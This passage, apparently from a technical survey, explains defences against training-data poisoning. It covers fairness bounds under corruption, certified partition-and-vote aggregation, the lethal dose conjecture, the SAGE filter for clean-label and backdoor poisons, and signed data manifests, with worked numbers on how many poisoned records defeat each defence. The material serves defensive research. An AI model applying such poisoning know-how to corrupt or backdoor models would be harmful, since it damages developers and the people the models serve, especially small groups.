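Very small groups get almost no protection because the allowance is a share of the whole population. For a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, an allowance of 0.005 permits any change. Hu and colleagues left Asian residents, about 2% of the data, out of their main comparisons because their error measure would stay small for such a group regardless.

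### How unfair an attacker can make any learner

*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves limits that apply to every learning algorithm. In its model, an attacker who knows the clean data and the algorithm can replace a randomly selected fraction ε of the training records with anything.

One of their measures of unfairness is the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable predictions. For some learning problems, an attacker has at least an even chance of increasing this gap by

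ε/(2π)

or more, where π is the smaller group's share and the increase can't exceed 100 percentage points. The model's overall accuracy remains the best possible, so a check on accuracy would show nothing wrong.

With 1% of the data corrupted, the bound is 5 points if the smaller group makes up 10% of the population and 50 points if it makes up 1%. Since ε = απ, the bound is half the group poisoning rate α. Another measure compares only people who deserve the favourable outcome, so its bound depends on the smaller share of the population that both belongs to the group and deserves that outcome.

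More data doesn't help, and the proof of a related theorem shows why. Imagine two rare kinds of job applicant, X and Y, and two possible worlds:

- In one world, every X is a qualified member of the minority and every Y is an unqualified member of the majority.
- In the other world, every Y is a qualified member of the minority and every X is an unqualified member of the majority.

The learner must accept either X or Y and reject the other. The attacker adds false records that match the other world until both versions are equally common. The training data then look the same in both worlds, so whatever rule the learner uses, it will often choose the wrong model in at least one of them.

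These bounds don't apply to every set of models. For example, a model that rejects everyone has no gap between groups, so a learner that can choose it can always be fair, though that model isn't useful.

Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that a fairly simple learner, which minimises the error on the corrupted data plus a penalty for the gap, does as well as possible up to a constant factor. But the constant is large. If ε is 1% and the smaller group has a 10% share, the lower bound on the extra gap is 5 points, while the corresponding term in the upper bound is 92 points.

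The bounds assume that the developer has only one dataset, of unknown quality. Konstantinov and Lampert therefore suggest that provably fair models may require strict control over data collection.

### Voting among models that share no data

Partition-and-vote defences limit how many models a poisoned record can affect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a fixed rule to assign each training record to one of k parts, based only on the record's contents. One model is trained on each part, and the models vote on every new input. Adding or removing a record changes one part and therefore at most one vote.

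Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "truck" over "car". If an attacker switches 19 votes from "truck" to "car", "truck" still wins 51 to 49, and a 20th switch ties the vote. The attacker therefore needs to add or remove at least 20 records to overturn the prediction, or 21 if the rule for ties favours "truck". Altering a record can affect two parts, because the record may move from one part to another, so 10 alterations could be enough.

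This guarantee is called a certificate, and it holds however the attacker designs the poison. It also applies when the training data are already poisoned. If the poisoned models vote 70 to 30 and the attacker added no more than 19 records, models trained on the clean data would have made the same prediction. A certificate shows only that the attacker didn't cause the prediction, which may still be wrong.

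The table shows how many changes can be made with the defence still certain to classify half of the test images correctly. In the label-only version, the developer assumes that all the images are genuine and only the labels may be false.

| Dataset | Version | Models | Changes withstood | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Any change | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | Any change | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
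| CIFAR-10 | Any change | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any change | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips only | 50 | 25 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |

Using more models allows larger winning margins, but each model trains on less data and makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the general version loses a lot of accuracy in order to guarantee that it withstands nine changes among 50,000 images. The most damaging subpopulation attack on CIFAR-10 added 126 images. The guarantee is a minimum, though, and a real attack may need many more than nine changes to succeed.

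The label-only version does much better because every model can learn visual features from all the images and needs labels only from its own part. It suits a developer who trusts the source of the images but not the people who labelled them.

A developer can also use certificates to protect a group. If 80% of a group's test records have correct predictions that withstand 20 changes to the training data, an attacker making that many changes can't push the group's accuracy below 80%. Levine and Feizi report results only for whole test sets, so the half of the images without this protection could include entire groups.

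*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) builds on the same idea and strengthens the certificates by using each record to train several models in a structured way. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that these defences also cover backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

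### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean records to make an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned records in a training set of N. Beyond that, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can reduce the prediction to guesswork.

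The intuition is that if N/n of the N training records are poisoned, a random sample of n records contains about one of them. If a learner needs 500 records and has 50,000, the lethal dose is on the order of 100 poisoned records. Such figures are rough because the conjecture leaves out a constant factor.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified problems, but nobody has proved the general case. In the first problem, every input has its own label, and one input's label reveals nothing about the others. In the second, the learner can already sort the inputs into classes and only has to find out which label belongs to each class. In the third, each class is a round cloud of normally distributed points.

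The conjecture concerns one input at a time, so n can differ between groups. Suppose a training set has 100,000 records and a learner must see five members of a group before it can classify new members correctly. If records outside the group are no help, the numbers are as follows:

| Group share | Records in the group | Records needed (n) | Lethal dose (N/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 50 | 2,000 |
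| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 5,000 | 20 |

In every row, the lethal dose is a fifth of the group's size, which is a group poisoning rate of 0.2. The attacker needs far fewer records to corrupt the rare group, but only because it is smaller. This scaling agrees, up to a constant, with the majority-vote theorems, in which the number of poisoned records also grows with the size of the group. If the group resembles other data with the same correct labels, the learner needs fewer records and the lethal dose is higher.

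If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote defences are within a constant factor of optimal, provided they use the most efficient learner and parts of about n records. In the last row of the table, 20 parts of 5,000 records would each contain about five members of the rare group. If all 20 models voted correctly, the defence would withstand about 10 added records. With 1,000 parts, about 90% of the models would be trained without any members of the group. The number of parts that works best for the whole dataset can therefore be much too high for a rare group.

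The conjecture also implies that developers can strengthen a defence by making learning more efficient. Wang and colleagues trained on automatically altered copies of the images, a standard technique called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, their models needed about half as much data to reach the same accuracy, and the number of changes the defence could withstand roughly doubled. That number more than tripled on a set of German traffic signs.

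The number of poisoned records needed to corrupt the prediction for one input may not be enough for a larger target. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the lethal dose conjecture overestimates the power of indiscriminate attacks, because different inputs may require different poisoned records. This is probably less of a problem for a subpopulation attack when the members of the group are similar.

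*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives another limit for attacks on chosen inputs. For some learning problems, the attacker can raise the expected error by on the order of √(dη), where η is the fraction of records the attacker may change and d is the dimension of the problem. Cutting η to a quarter of its value therefore only halves this bound.

### Cleaning the data with a few verified examples

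A developer who has found some poisoned records can search for others like them. SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in 2026, does this with images and targets clean-label attacks, in which the labels stay correct.

SAGE uses a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate set of photographs, to turn each image into 256 numbers. It compares every training image with a small set of images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. An image's estimated probability of being poisoned is

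(total weight of the verified poisoned images) / (total weight of all verified images).

Each verified image has a weight of exp(τ × similarity), so the most similar images count most. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the verified set had 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. Suppose τ is 13 and a training image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned images and 0.7 to all the clean ones. Each poisoned image then has about 13.5 times the weight of a clean one, which gives a score of 0.57, and SAGE removes the image. If its similarity to the poisoned images is 0.85 instead, the score is 0.41 and SAGE keeps it.

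Han and colleagues tested three attacks designed to make a model misclassify one particular image. On CIFAR-10, each attack poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images, and they ran 20 trials at each of three strengths.

| Attack | Success without a defence | Success with SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15–35% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 95–100% | 0% |
| Gradient matching | 75–100% | 0–5% |

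SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed 769 to 995 images, about a third to a half of which were clean. EPIC, a competing defence, removed over 9,000 images, and about 20,000 in the gradient matching tests.

In the gradient matching tests, accuracy was about 95% without a defence and 90% with SAGE. The removed images are unlikely to explain the drop, because SAGE discarded less than 2% of the data. Another defence discarded only about 0.5% and had a similar drop in accuracy, which suggests that the researchers trained the defended and undefended models differently.

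SAGE was less effective in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only about half of the poisoned images, though this still cut the bullseye polytope attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it lowered success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%.

The verified clean images need to cover all classes. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. It also needed about five verified poisoned images instead of two. The same problem could affect a rare group within a class. If no verified clean image resembles the group, its clean images may look closer to the poisoned ones, and SAGE would delete them.

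Finding two poisoned images can require inspecting far more than the 22 images that are verified. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert would have to inspect about 200 random images to come across two. If the expert recognised only 14% of the poisoned images, as the professional annotators in earlier tests did, finding two would require inspecting about 1,400.

Han and colleagues did not test SAGE on subpopulation attacks that use false labels. The score depends only on the image, so an image gets the same score whether its label is true or false. If the verified poisoned images came from the targeted group, SAGE might remove the whole group. Comparing only images with the same label could reduce this problem. Han and colleagues also discuss attackers who make their poisoned images more varied to evade SAGE, but leave testing this to future work.

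### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Data records can show that someone changed a dataset even when the change is too small for a statistical test to detect. They rely on cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different string, and no one knows a practical way to make another file with the same string.

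A developer can hash every record and store the hashes in a list called a manifest. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme proposes signed records of this kind as a remedy for label flipping. If someone had hashed each truck recording together with its label before the attack, checking the hashes again afterwards would have identified all 48 relabelled recordings. The check would work equally well for one changed label among a billion. However, if the hashes covered only the sound files, the check would miss all 48 false labels.

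Hashes alone aren't enough, because an attacker who can edit the data may also be able to edit the manifest. If the developer digitally signs the manifest with a private key, anyone with the matching public key can check that it hasn't changed since. A timestamp from an independent service shows that the manifest existed by a certain date, so someone who steals the private key still can't pass off a new manifest as an old one.

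Hashes can also protect datasets that consist of web addresses. If the dataset's creators publish a hash of each original image, a developer can detect when the new owner of an expired domain has replaced an image. Websites also resize and compress images for harmless reasons, which changes their hashes, so the developer would have to discard some good images or check them another way.

A record with a valid signature can still be false. If a clinician labels a sick patient as healthy and the hospital signs the record, the signature protects the false label from later changes by outsiders just as it would a true one. The same applies to false web pages that an attacker publishes before anyone collects them. Poisoned records added through ordinary contributions, as in many subpopulation attacks, therefore leave no mismatch for a signature check to detect.

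A manifest of the stored data doesn't reveal changes during training either. In *(A)iSpy*, malicious code changed labels in memory, so the files on disk would still match their hashes. To detect this kind of attack, the developer also has to verify the training software and the code that computes features.

Signatures are still useful after false records have entered the data, because they can show who supplied each record. If a developer discovers that one contributor has submitted false labels, the developer can remove everything from that contributor and retrain.

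A developer could also combine contributor signatures with partition-and-vote training by putting all of a contributor's records in the same part. One contributor could then change only one vote, however many records they submitted. In the example with 70 votes to 30, an attacker would need at least 20 contributor accounts instead of 20 records. This helps only if opening many accounts is difficult.

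### What the developer needs to know in advance

The methods require different kinds of knowledge, and each leaves a different weakness.

| Method | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multigroup correction | A list of groups and a way to tell who belongs to them | Poison inside a listed group, and groups missing from the list |
| Partition-and-vote training | An upper limit on the number of changed records | Inputs on which the vote is close |
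| SAGE | Verified poisoned images, and clean ones that cover the data | Poison that doesn't resemble the verified examples |
| Signed and timestamped manifest | Data that were correct when someone signed them, and a secure key | Records that were already false |

A developer can use partition-and-vote training or a manifest without knowing which group an attacker will choose. The developer can also compute the votes without knowing how much of the data is poisoned, but needs an upper limit on the amount to decide which predictions to trust. TRIM and SEVER also depend on an estimate of this amount.
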